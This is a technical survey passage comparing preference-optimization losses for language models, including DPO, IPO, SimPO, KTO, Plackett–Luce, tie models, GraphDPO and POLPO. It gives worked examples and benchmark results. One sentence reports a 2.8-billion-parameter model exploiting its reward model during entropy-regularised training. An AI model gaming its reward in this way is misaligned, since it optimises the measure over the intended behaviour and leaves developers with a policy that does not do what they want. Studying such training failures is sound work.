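Azar and colleagues' main complaint about DPO concerns pairs on which every recorded judgement agrees. If every label prefers A to B, no finite reward difference fits best. An infinite difference gives B a probability of zero in the optimal policy, and the penalty in the objective cannot prevent this at any finite β.

Such certainty is usually an artifact of having few labels per pair. If 80% of judges prefer A, three judges will all choose A about half the time. With only one label per pair, every preference looks certain.

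IPO keeps a finite target even when all judges prefer A to B. If the reference model gives A and B equal probabilities, IPO's best policy gives A a probability of 0.993 when β is 0.1, 0.62 when β is 1 and 0.51 when β is 10. DPO's best policy gives A a probability of 1 in all three cases.

Azar and colleagues checked this by training small policies on three responses for 18,000 steps. When the data ranked the responses from best to worst, DPO moved all the probability to the top one at every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model as β rose. DPO also drove the probability of a response that never won towards zero. They consider this second problem the more common danger in practice, because when there are many possible responses and little data, some responses appear rarely or only once and may never win a comparison.

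RLHF fits its reward model to the same labels, so it should have the same problem. Azar and colleagues argue that it avoids the problem because developers regularise reward models, which therefore underfit and never produce the enormous rewards that fitting the labels exactly would require. DPO has no separate reward model, so it can't avoid the problem this way.

The argument applies to DPO trained until its loss can fall no further. Developers stop much earlier, and Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can limit the overfitting. Tang and colleagues add that preferences between real responses are almost never unanimous and that the logistic loss is reasonably well behaved in practice. In their experiments, both β and the number of training steps affected the KL divergence, and one could partly substitute for the other. The penalty still had an effect, because the results depended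 on β. At β = 0.01, DPO easily drifted far enough from the reference model to hurt quality, and at β = 100 it stayed too close to reach its best performance.

Shared parameters also limit how far a gap grows. Azar and colleagues' small policies had a separate parameter for each response, so nothing stopped a gap from growing. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. If the more detailed response wins in 73 of 100 similar pairs, an update that favours detail improves the fit to 73 labels and worsens the fit to the other 27. As long as the model learns what the pairs have in common, it fits a 73% preference rather than 100 certain ones. This limit weakens if the model is large enough, or trained for long enough, to memorise individual pairs.

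These replies make the problem manageable, but developers must still decide when to stop training. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) remark in *TGDPO* that conventional preference methods do not commonly produce satisfactory policies once the loss has converged.

### Pairwise losses without a reference model

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, had two objections to DPO's score. It requires a reference model during training, which takes memory and computation. It also differs from the quantity that guides generation, which is roughly the average log-probability of the response under the policy alone. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) uses that average as the score:

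−log σ((β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ)

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a positive margin. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5, far above the 0.1 in the DPO examples because averages per token are small numbers, and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5.

The loss divides by length because a summed log-probability penalises long responses. When the chosen response is the longer one, the policy has to inflate the probability of long text to rank the pair correctly. Without the division, the trained models produced longer and worse responses. The margin γ comes from classification, where requiring a wider separation between classes often improves performance on new data. The gradient keeps widening the gap even after the score difference reaches γ, where the loss is still 0.69.

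SimPO has no KL penalty, but Meng and colleagues still observed low divergence. They attribute it to a small learning rate, varied training data and the tendency of language models to retain what they have already learned.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) later supplied a derivation. It replaces the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r/β), and the steps used to derive DPO give the DPO loss with log π_θ in place of the log-ratio. This is equivalent to DPO with a reference model that assigns every response equal probability. The derivation does not produce the division by length or the margin, which Çağatan and Akgün describe as practical additions.

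The derivation doesn't explain why SimPO is stable, either. When the researchers used the entropy bonus in actual reinforcement learning, a 2.8-billion-parameter model exploited the reward model at every setting they tried and failed to improve on its starting point. With a KL penalty, training was stable even at a higher learning rate. They suspect that SimPO's fixed dataset and margin partly substitute for a reference model.

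Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which Hong and colleagues introduced in *ORPO* (2024), drops both the reference model and the separate SFT stage:

−log p(y_w|x) − λ log σ(log-odds of y_w − log-odds of y_l)

The first term is an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, and the second is a pairwise loss on log-odds. Hong and colleagues arrived at this design by re-examining what supervised fine-tuning contributes to preference training. For the example pair, the log-odds differ by 0.64, so the pairwise term is 0.42 when λ is 1.

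### What a pairwise loss leaves undetermined

If s_w and s_l are the two scores and both change by the same amount c, their difference stays the same:

(s_w + c) − (s_l + c) = s_w − s_l

A purely pairwise loss does not change when the same constant c is added to the scores of both responses. When the scores are log-ratios, this shift multiplies both probabilities by e^c. For example, the IPO loss at β = 0.1 is zero when the chosen and rejected responses have log-ratios of +2 and −3, but also when they have log-ratios of −20 and −25, where the policy has almost stopped producing the chosen response.

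Such a shift is harmless in a separate reward model, because dividing by Z(x) removes it from the optimal policy. But a policy's probabilities must sum to 1, so if the probabilities of both responses fall, the lost probability goes to other responses.

Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, A, B and C, that are equally likely under the reference model. Judges compare only A and B. If all judges prefer A and β is 0.1, the IPO loss is lowest when A is about 148 times as likely as B. Infinitely many policies have this ratio and therefore the same loss. One gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.993, 0.007 and 0. Another gives them probabilities of 0.0993, 0.0007 and 0.9, so it usually produces C, which nobody has judged.

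The same is true of DPO whenever its best gap is finite, and of SimPO if the shift applies to average log-probabilities. The extra terms in SLiC-HF and ORPO partly close the loophole. ORPO's fine-tuning term rises when the chosen response becomes less likely. SLiC-HF's extra term rises when y_ref becomes less likely, but y_ref may not be the chosen response. A later section covers how far the chosen response's probability falls in practice.

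### Pointwise losses

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) needs no pairs at all, only a label of good or bad for each response. Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced it in *KTO* (2024) to maximise the usefulness of a model's outputs directly, rather than the likelihood of recorded preferences. The idea comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. With r̂ again for the implicit reward, the loss on one response is

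- λ_w [1 − σ(r̂ − z)] if the label is good
- λ_l [1 − σ(z − r̂)] if the label is bad

The reference point z is β times the average KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. The weights λ_w and λ_l can compensate when a dataset has many more labels of one kind than the other. Meng and colleagues print the second line with the opposite sign, which would make training raise the scores of bad responses. *MR-Align* (2025), a paper on factual accuracy in reasoning models, defines KTO's loss as the weight minus the value of the response, which agrees with the version here.

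Noise contrastive alignment (NCA), which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses zero as the reference point. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' notation, its loss on a pair is

−log σ(r̂_w) − ½ log σ(−r̂_w) − ½ log σ(−r̂_l)

The first two terms push the chosen response's implicit reward, r̂_w, in opposite directions and balance when it is log 2, or about 0.69. At β = 0.1, this makes the chosen response about 1,000 times as likely as under the reference model. The last term pushes the rejected response's implicit reward down without limit. If a response wins a share q of its comparisons and the policy can set its implicit reward freely, the loss is lowest when that reward is log(2q). A response that wins half the time therefore keeps the probability that the reference model gave it.

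APO-Zero, a form of anchored preference optimization that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues published in 2025, has the simplest formula:

−σ(r̂_w) + σ(r̂_l)

This loss equals KTO's, apart from a constant, when KTO's weights are both 1 and z is zero. Under either loss, a response that wins more than half its comparisons should become as likely as possible, and the probability of one that wins fewer than half should fall to zero. If a response wins exactly half, its labels cancel out.

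Gorbatovski and colleagues also count calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO) and aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) as pointwise. With ρ_w and ρ_l for the two log-ratios, Cal-DPO's loss is

−log σ(ρ_w − ρ_l) + (ρ_w − 1/(2β))² + (ρ_l + 1/(2β))²

The first term of Cal-DPO's loss is pairwise, so the classification depends on the other two, which are squared terms that give each response its own target. When β is 0.1, the targets are +5 for the chosen response and −5 for the rejected one. For the example pair, the squared terms push the chosen response up with a force of 6 and the rejected one down with a force of 4, while the pairwise term adds less than 0.01 to each. The classification fits Cal-DPO's behaviour, although the squared terms also pull a response back if it overshoots its target.

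ASFT is easier to classify. Like ORPO, it adds a preference term on log-odds to a fine-tuning loss, but the term treats the two responses separately:

−log σ(log-odds of y_w) − log σ(−log-odds of y_l)

Since σ turns log-odds back into p, the ASFT loss is −log p(y_w|x) − log(1 − p(y_l|x)), the standard loss for labelling single items as good or bad. For the example pair, it is 1.16, while ORPO's preference term is 0.42. Gorbatovski and colleagues prove that ASFT's loss is never smaller than ORPO's, so a low ASFT loss guarantees a low ORPO loss.

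Pointwise losses change when both log-ratios shift together, but by different amounts. If the example pair's log-ratios fall from +2 and −3 to −1 and −6, DPO's loss stays at 0.47, while Cal-DPO's rises from 13 to 37. KTO's loss, summed over the two responses with z fixed at 0.1, rises only from 0.876 to 0.882.

### One pair under four losses

The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes on the example pair's log-probabilities as the policy moves the two responses further apart. Each cell gives the push on the chosen response, then on the rejected one, and a plus sign means upwards. β is 0.1 for DPO, IPO and KTO. For SimPO, β is 2 and γ is 1. KTO's weights are 1 and its z is fixed at 0.1.

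| Loss | Log-ratios +2, −3 | Log-ratios +4, −6 | Log-ratios +20, −30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.038, −0.038 | +0.027, −0.027 | +0.0007, −0.0007 |
| IPO | 0, 0 | −10, +10 | −90, +90 |
| SimPO | +0.011, −0.022 | +0.010, −0.020 | +0.004, −0.009 |
| KTO | +0.025, −0.024 | +0.024, −0.022 | +0.011, −0.004 |

The numbers are comparable within a row but not between rows, because multiplying a loss by a positive constant changes the numbers in its row without changing its minimiser. Common optimisers also largely cancel the effect of such constants.

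For all four losses, the comparison starts from a pair that the policy already ranks correctly by that loss's own score. IPO's gradient is zero at its target gap of 5. Above that gap, IPO lowers the probability of the chosen response and raises that of the rejected one. DPO keeps widening the gap, but its gradient at a gap of 50 is less than 2% of its gradient at a gap of 5.

SimPO's gradient shrinks more slowly, because a change of 18 in the log-probability of a 100-token response changes the per-token average by only 0.18. Its gradient is also twice as large on the total log-probability of the rejected response as on that of the chosen one, because the rejected response has half as many tokens.

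KTO pushes chosen responses up and rejected responses down separately, and each push weakens as the response's implicit reward moves away from the reference point z. A rejected response whose implicit reward is far above z therefore gets almost no push downwards, whereas DPO pushes hardest on the pairs it has misordered most badly. This makes KTO slow to correct large errors, but also less likely to be misled by a wrong label on a response that the policy already scores confidently.

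### Responses in the middle of the order

Most of these losses treat each pair in isolation, but a response can win one comparison and lose another. In the earlier example (A ≻ B, A ≻ C, B ≻ D and C ≻ D), B and C each lose to A and beat D. Suppose again that training can set each response's score freely.

A pointwise loss does not take into account which response B beat or lost to, only that B was chosen once and rejected once, and the same holds for C. NCA leaves B and C at their reference probabilities, raises A and lowers D. Cal-DPO puts B and C very close to zero, with targets of about +5 for A and −5 for D. In KTO with equal weights and in APO-Zero, the gradients from the two labels cancel, so the scores of B and C depend on where they started and what the network learned from other prompts.

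Counting wins and losses this way can distort the order when some pairs are compared more often than others. If B loses to A three times and beats D once, it wins only a quarter of its comparisons. KTO and APO-Zero then push both B and D down, although every judgement is consistent with B being second best. DPO would keep B above D and continue to widen the gap between them.

IPO satisfies the original four judgements exactly by placing A 5 points above B and C, and D 5 points below them. This makes B and C equal, although the data contain no comparison between them. Adding A ≻ D, which transitivity already implies, sets a target gap of 5 between A and D, but the other pairs put them 10 apart. The best compromise puts 3.75 points between neighbouring levels and 7.5 between A and D. Adding an implied pair therefore changes the policy IPO trains toward, even though the order stays the same.

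## Losses for rankings, ties and incomparable responses

A developer with a ranking of several responses can still use a pairwise loss by splitting the ranking into pairs. A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of nine gives 36. These pairs carry less information than 36 separate judgements would, because transitivity implies most of them.

OpenAI's annotators ranked between four and nine responses per prompt for InstructGPT. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that the reward model overfitted in a single pass if they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so it could contribute to eight separate updates during that pass. The team solved the problem by keeping all of a prompt's pairs in the same batch and averaging their losses, which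 also saved computation because the reward model had to score each response only once.

### The likelihood of a whole ranking

The Plackett–Luce model assigns a probability to the ranking as a whole. It builds the ranking from the top, by choosing the best of all K responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, a response's chance of being next is proportional to the exponential of its score:

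P(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ y_K) = product over k = 1, …, K − 1 of exp(s_k) / [exp(s_k) + exp(s_{k+1}) + … + exp(s_K)]

If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, A comes first with probability 0.67, and B then comes before C with probability 0.73. The ranking A B C therefore has a probability of 0.49. With only two responses, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so the term with Z(x) cancels as it does in DPO. Rafailov and colleagues used this to write a version of DPO for complete rankings.

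The two models also give the same probability for every pair. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) includes a proof that the Plackett–Luce probability of A coming before B depends only on the scores of A and B, however many other responses the ranking contains.

The two likelihoods differ for the ranking as a whole. If A, B and C have equal scores, each of the six rankings has a probability of 1/6. Splitting the ranking gives three pairs, each with a probability of 1/2, for a product of 1/8. The product is smaller because it treats the comparisons as independent, which assigns a quarter of the probability to cycles that no ranking can contain.

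Training on the ranking also changes the scores differently from training on the split pairs. When all three scores are equal, the gradient of the Plackett–Luce log-likelihood is 2/3 for A, 1/6 for B and −5/6 for C. The gradient of the split log-likelihood is 1 for A, −1 for C and 0 for B, whose win and loss cancel.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compared the two likelihoods in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assumed that judges follow the Plackett–Luce model and that the reward is a linear function of known features. Under these assumptions, the estimates from both likelihoods converge to the true reward as the number of rankings grows, but the full likelihood uses large samples more efficiently. Splitting a ranking therefore loses some precision but doesn't bias the result, at least when all annotators share the same scores.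 The next section covers what can be learned from rankings when annotators' scores differ.

### Lists and sets of responses

Preference ranking optimization (PRO), which Feifan Song and colleagues published in 2024, trains the policy on a Plackett–Luce loss. It scores each response by its average log-probability per token and adds a fine-tuning loss on the top-ranked response.

The main version of listwise preference optimization (LiPO), from Tianqi Liu and colleagues (2025), compares responses in pairs and gives the pairs unequal weights. A pair's weight is how much a standard measure of ranking quality would change if the two responses swapped places in the policy's current ranking. If four responses have quality labels of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the policy ranks them in that order, the pair in first and fourth place gets about 20 times the weight of the pair in third and fourth place.

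Multi-preference optimization (MPO), from Gupta and colleagues (2024), needs only a set of chosen responses and a set of rejected ones. Leaving out the weights that it can give to individual responses, its loss is

−log [sum of exp(s) over chosen responses / sum of exp(s) over all responses]

One high-scoring chosen response is enough to make this loss small. If the two chosen responses score 5 and −5 and the two rejected ones both score 0, the fraction is 0.987, even though one chosen response scores lower than both rejected ones. SWEPO, a closely related method from the same team, weights the responses in each set.

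MPO does not order the responses within a set, so it can handle data with two levels of quality and many ties. PRO needs a strict ranking. If three of eight answers to a maths problem are correct, the developer has to invent an order for the three correct answers and another for the five wrong ones, and the loss then trains the policy to reproduce both orders.

### Ties as a third outcome

Alternatively, a model can give ties their own probability. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model in this way in 1967, and Roger Davidson proposed a different extension in 1970. Let d be the score of A minus the score of B.

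In the Rao–Kupper model, a judge declares a winner only if the difference is large enough to notice. With a threshold t ≥ 0, A wins with probability σ(d − t), B wins with probability σ(−d − t), and they tie with the remaining probability. In the Davidson model, the probabilities are proportional to exp(d/2) for A winning, exp(−d/2) for B winning and a constant ν for a tie.

The table shows the predictions for a difference of one point, with t = 0.5 and ν = 0.65. With these values, both models predict that judges call a tie in 24% of pairs where the two responses are equally good.

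| Model | A better | Tie | B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.73 | none | 0.27 |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Davidson | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

Davidson's model keeps the odds of A being preferred to B at 2.7 to 1, as in the Bradley–Terry model, so the judgements that aren't ties still follow Bradley–Terry. The Rao–Kupper model raises the odds to 3.4 to 1, because a judge who overlooks small differences picks the weaker response less often.

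In both models, the loss on a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal. Training on a tie therefore pulls the scores together, which is a mistake when the responses are incomparable and the dataset has stored them as a tie.

### Learned thresholds for degrees of preference

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) extended the threshold idea to labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Reward-model developers had already used such labels, but they chose the corresponding numbers by hand. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin of up to 3, depending on the strength of the preference, from the difference in rewards. Other teams multiplied the loss by a number that grew with the strength, or replaced the label with a probability, such as 0.95 for a strong preference and 0.65 for a negligible one.

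The new framework divides the possible reward differences into intervals, one for each label, and learns the boundaries together with the reward model. If ζ_lower and ζ_upper are the boundaries of the recorded label's interval, the loss is

−log [σ(ζ_upper − d) − σ(ζ_lower − d)]

With only the labels "better", "tie" and "worse" and boundaries at −t and t, this is the Rao–Kupper model. With more labels, weak preferences also limit the score difference. If "slightly better" covers differences from 0.5 to 1.5, the loss for a pair with that label is lowest at a difference of 1, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss keeps decreasing as the difference grows.

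The boundaries need a penalty on their size. Without one, if every reward difference lies in the correct interval, multiplying all rewards and boundaries by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss, so training has no finite optimum.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three language models of seven or eight billion parameters on two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and scored them on two benchmarks. Their best version uses symmetric boundaries, so that "A is slightly better" and "B is slightly better" cover intervals of the same size. It beat each of the three older methods in at least nine of the twelve comparisons, but beat all three in only seven. On average it improves on the older methods, though less consistently than the paper's claim to match or exceed them suggests.

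The evidence that the model learned degrees of preference is stronger. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact label for 29.7% and came within one level for 72.5%. The older reward models, with boundaries fitted after training, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%, respectively. Shifting every training label by one level barely changed the benchmark scores, probably because the boundaries moved with the labels.

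They also report that the average size of a wrong margin fell by 87% compared with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, from 3.83 to 0.50. Some of this drop may only reflect a smaller scale, because the penalty on the boundaries also holds down the rewards and may have shrunk correct margins too. The number of errors, which does not depend on the scale, fell by 35%.

In this framework, the middle label means that the annotator finds the responses about equal or is unsure which is better. The loss pulls the two scores together in both cases. In HelpSteer3, zeros come from split votes on a slight preference, so it is reasonable to treat those responses as nearly equal. This would be less appropriate for a dataset in which annotators often mark pairs as impossible to rank.

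### GraphDPO: one contrast for each response

GraphDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues proposed in *Beyond Pairs*, represents an order as a graph with an arrow from each response to every response that it beats. For each response y_i that beats at least one other, the loss is

−s_i + log [exp(s_i) + sum of exp(s_j) over all y_j that y_i beats]

where s is the implicit reward. Each term is the negative log-probability of choosing y_i from a group that contains only y_i and the responses below it. The method averages these terms over the responses that beat something. With two responses and one comparison, this is the DPO loss. Pairs without an arrow add nothing, so the loss does not need an invented order for ties.

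In all their experiments, Liu and colleagues arranged the responses in layers by test result. One real programming problem had eight responses that passed 100%, 100%, 60%, 60%, 60%, 0%, 0% and 0% of the tests, which gives three layers and 21 arrows. When all scores are equal, the loss terms together push each response in the top layer up with a force of 0.86 and each in the middle layer up with 0.46. They push each response in the bottom layer down with 1.04, because five other responses beat it.

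When responses are arranged in layers, computing the loss takes time proportional to the number of responses, because all responses in a layer are preferred to the same set of others and the computer can reuse one running total. A general partial order can require time proportional to the number of arrows.

Liu and colleagues put programs with the same pass rate in one layer, even if they pass different tests. A tie model would pull these programs' scores together. GraphDPO does not do this directly, because it does not compare programs within a layer. But it ranks all programs in a layer the same way against every program outside it, which can add comparisons that the test results don't support.

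Yamashita and colleagues give an example with three programs and three tests, where 1 means that the program passes:

- y₁: (1, 1, 0)
- y₂: (0, 0, 1)
- y₃: (1, 0, 0)

One program Pareto-dominates another if it passes every test that the other passes and at least one more. Here y₁ dominates y₃, and y₂ is incomparable with both, because it alone passes the third test. Layers cannot reproduce this order, because y₂ would have to share a layer with both y₁ and y₃, which are in different layers. Layers based on pass rates put y₂ beside y₃, which adds the preference y₁ ≻ y₂. Moving y₂ beside y₁ would add y₂ ≻ y₃ instead.

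The GraphDPO loss itself does not require layers. If the only arrow goes from y₁ to y₃, the loss is the DPO loss on that pair and does not depend on y₂.

### POLPO: adding up the compatible rankings

Partial-order likelihood policy optimization (POLPO), which Yamashita and colleagues introduced, starts from the Plackett–Luce model. It computes the probability that a ranking drawn from the model agrees with every comparison in the partial order, by adding up the probabilities of all its linear extensions:

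loss = −log [sum of P(ranking) over all linear extensions]

The scores are again implicit rewards. Ao Liu, Zhao and colleagues had already used this likelihood in *Learning Plackett–Luce Mixtures from Partial Preferences* (2019). POLPO uses it to train language models. The policy generates the responses during training, and automatic tests determine their order.

The three programs have three linear extensions: y₁ y₂ y₃, y₁ y₃ y₂ and y₂ y₁ y₃. Their probabilities add up to

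exp(s₁) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₃)]

The score of y₂ cancels, so POLPO, like GraphDPO without layers, reduces to DPO on the pair y₁ and y₃. The loss does not directly raise or lower the probability of y₂, but training may still change it because the network uses the same parameters for every response.

With eight responses, a partial order can have thousands of linear extensions, so listing them would be slow. Yamashita and colleagues use a dynamic program, a method that solves each smaller problem once and stores the answer. For a set R of responses that the ranking has not yet placed, let H(R) be the probability of placing them all without violating a comparison. The calculation starts from H = 1 for the empty set and uses

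H(R) = sum over eligible i of [exp(s_i) / sum of exp(s_j) over all j in R] × H(R without i)

A response is eligible if R contains no response that should come before it. The denominator also includes the ineligible responses, because the Plackett–Luce model gives them some probability too. Without them, the probabilities of the eligible responses would always sum to 1 and the policy would learn nothing.

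In the first section's example, A is above B and C, which are both above D. If all four have equal scores, H is 1 for {D} and 1/2 for both {B, D} and {C, D}. For {B, C, D}, either B or C can come first, so H is 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. A has a 1/4 chance of coming first overall, so the probability of the whole partial order is 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. A direct count gives the same result, since two of the 24 possible rankings are compatible with the partial order.

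Eight responses have at most 256 subsets, compared with 40,320 rankings. In the programming experiments, replacing GRPO's loss with this one added less than 0.1% to the training time. But the number of subsets doubles with each extra response, and the implementation skips a prompt if more than 16 responses are linked by incomparable pairs.

### When the two losses differ

Suppose a and b are both better than c but are not ranked against each other. The compatible rankings are a > b > c and b > a > c. If all three responses have equal scores, each ranking has a probability of 1/6, so POLPO gives the partial order a probability of 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. Two separate DPO terms give 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. GraphDPO also gives 1/4, because it contrasts a with c in one term and b with c in another.

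The comparisons are not independent in a ranking. If a comes before c, three equally likely rankings remain (a b c, a c b and b a c), and b comes before c in two of them, so the conditional probability that b comes before c is 2/3. The probability that both a and b come before c is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

Reversing the example so that a beats both b and c changes GraphDPO's result. GraphDPO now contrasts a with b and c in a single term, and its probability at equal scores is 1/3, the same as POLPO's. Two DPO terms still give 1/4. In general, the product of GraphDPO's terms equals POLPO's likelihood when each response has at most one other response directly above it.

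The four-response example has D directly below both B and C, so each of the three losses treats the example differently. The table gives the probability of the order at equal scores and the push on each response. The pushes are calculated from the sum of each method's terms, before any averaging.

| Loss | Probability | Push on A | Push on B and on C | Push on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all five pairs | 1/32 | +1.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
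| GraphDPO | 1/16 | +0.75 | +0.25 | −1.25 |
| POLPO | 1/12 | +0.75 | +0.17 | −1.08 |

Ties can also produce this difference. If two programs pass every test and a third fails them all, the first two are tied above the third, and at equal scores POLPO's probability is again 1/3 and GraphDPO's is 1/4. In Yamashita and colleagues' programming data, the two objectives differed for 80 to 90% of the groups of responses that contained any comparison, mostly because several responses had the same test results.

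### Tests of GraphDPO

Liu and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH, and on APPS, a set of programming problems. The policy generated eight responses per prompt during training. Every preference method could use all eight, but DPO used only the best and worst. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the maths problems and the pass rate on hidden tests for APPS.

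| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.9 | 32.8 | 44.2 |
| GRPO | 85.6 | 84.0 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 87.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| PRO | 88.8 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| LiPO | 89.7 | 85.4 | 69.0 |
| MPO | 90.0 | 84.5 | 67.7 |
| SWEPO | 91.3 | 85.0 | 67.4 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 |
| GraphDPO with reference solutions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 73.8 |

The preference methods' scores are averaged over several training runs, and GraphDPO's lead is larger than the variation between runs. On MATH, training cut responses off at 2,000 tokens, which is short for a model that writes out long reasoning. Part of the gain from 32.8% may therefore come from learning to finish within the limit.

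An answer to a maths problem is either right or wrong, so these orders have only two layers. Liu and colleagues therefore attribute the gains on maths to the treatment of ties and the separate contrast for each correct answer. An experiment with only two responses per prompt suggests that ties matter a good deal. In that setting, PRO and GraphDPO both reduce to DPO when one answer is right and the other wrong. When both are right or both are wrong, PRO still imposes an order, while GraphDPO skips the pair. GraphDPO scored 88.8% on GSM8K and PRO 86.7%, but each was run only once.

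The method in the last row of the table ranks a known correct solution above the model's own attempts. On GSM8K, including this solution added 3.0 points with two responses per prompt but only 0.3 with eight, when at least one of the model's attempts was usually correct.

APPS can produce more layers, because programs may pass only some of the tests. GraphDPO improved on the starting model by 16.8 points on problems with two layers, 25.9 on those with three and 36.2 on those with four or more. Liu and colleagues attribute this pattern to the multi-layer structure. But the last group had only 13 problems, and the comparison does not include the other methods. Any training method may have more room to help on problems where the starting model's programs pass different numbers of tests.

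Layers based on pass rates also can't test how GraphDPO handles a general partial order. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

### Tests of POLPO

Yamashita and colleagues first compared POLPO with GRPO on a small artificial task in which a policy fills in the branches of a FizzBuzz program. The program must print "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and otherwise the input itself. It is tested on every input from 1 to 60. In the largest search space, POLPO reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program after about 100,000 sampled programs, and it did so in all five runs for each of three pairs of numbers. GRPO never reached 90% within 512,000 programs when it was rewarded only for passing every test. With the pass rate as its reward, it reached 90% in three of the five runs for two of the pairs and in one of the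 five for the third.

The task also shows how a pass rate can be misleading. When the two numbers are 3 and 11, 33 is the only one of the 60 test inputs that requires "FizzBuzz", so a program can fail on it and still pass nearly every test. After training on about 154,000 programs, the policy that used pass rates passed 98% of the tests on average but had only a 0.03% chance of handling 33 correctly. The policy that used POLPO had a 99.3% chance.

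The main experiments used real programming problems and instructions with several requirements, such as a word limit and a required format. The programming problems came from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each, and the instructions came from the IFM5 and MulDimIF datasets. All methods used the same test results, and DPO and GraphDPO used the same Pareto comparisons as POLPO. The figures are the percentage of responses that met every requirement.

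| Method | MBPP, 0.6B model | MBPP, 4B model | APPS | IFM5 | MulDimIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, reward for passing all | 41.5 | 66.5 | 23.6 | 56.4 | 88.3 |
| GRPO, reward for pass rate | 42.5 | 66.6 | 23.3 | 57.1 | 89.1 |
| DPO on Pareto pairs | 39.7 | 66.3 | 21.7 | 61.0 | 89.0 |
| GraphDPO on Pareto pairs | 41.3 | 65.9 | 21.8 | 59.6 | 89.7 |
| POLPO | 44.7 | 67.9 | 25.9 | 61.3 | 90.1 |

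POLPO scores highest in every column, and its clearest lead is on MBPP with the smaller model, where the results are averages of three runs. Its lead over DPO on IFM5 is only 0.3 points, about the size of the variation between runs. The APPS results come from one run per method. The next-best method there, REINFORCE++, which also uses reinforcement learning, reached 24.3%, or 16 fewer problems out of 1,000 than POLPO.

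On IFM5, all three methods that use Pareto comparisons beat both versions of GRPO by at least 2.5 points, so the choice of comparisons seems to matter more than the loss. On the programming problems, DPO and GraphDPO did worse than GRPO with the same comparisons, so the loss matters there. Adding Pareto-based weights to GRPO's update did not help either, and the smaller model scored 40.5% on MBPP with this change.

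Yamashita and colleagues also ran POLPO with programs ordered by pass rate. On MBPP, this version reached 42.0% with the smaller model and 67.4% with the larger one, compared with 44.7% and 67.9% for the Pareto version. They conclude that Pareto comparisons are more informative, but their data make the size of the effect hard to explain. At most about 7% of the smaller model's groups, and about 2% of the larger model's, contained two programs with different results where neither dominated the other. In nearly all the other groups, both versions receive the same order. Small differences may have accumulated over training, but the pass-rate version also varied by about two points between runs, and the researchers reused the learning rate they had selected for the Pareto version.

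APPS and AceCode, another programming dataset, are better tests of incomparability because 14 to 23% of their groups had such conflicts. After training on AceCode, POLPO and GRPO both scored 78.0% on HumanEval, an outside benchmark, and POLPO scored 1.9 points higher on problems from MBPP. These results also come from one run per method.

MathIF combines maths problems with formatting requirements. When the model could reason before answering, POLPO had the highest combined score, with a correct answer that also met every requirement on 33.8% of the problems, compared with 31.9% for DPO. Without reasoning, POLPO again had the highest combined score, but GRPO with a reward for passing everything got more of the maths right, 31.4% compared with 26.9% for POLPO.

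GraphDPO beat GRPO on APPS in Liu and colleagues' experiments but lost to it in Yamashita and colleagues' experiments. The two teams used different models, training problems and measures of success. Yamashita and colleagues also built the graph from Pareto comparisons instead of pass rates and left out the reference solutions. Each team ran the competing methods itself, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

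POLPO learns nothing from a group in which no response dominates another, even if every response fails at least one requirement. Such groups made up at most about 1% of the programming data, but they could become common when many requirements conflict.

All the orders in these experiments came from automatic checks. Human comparisons can contain a cycle, unlike a Pareto order built from test results. No complete ranking agrees with a cycle, so POLPO's likelihood would be zero whatever the scores, and a developer would have to remove some comparisons before training. Liu and colleagues suggest giving uncertain comparisons a fractional weight in GraphDPO, but they have not tested this.

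## What theory says when the comparisons form no order

Comparisons can form a cycle even when no annotator has made a mistake, so a developer who deletes comparisons until no cycle remains may be wrong to assume that some of them were mistakes. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is complete and consistent, but two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

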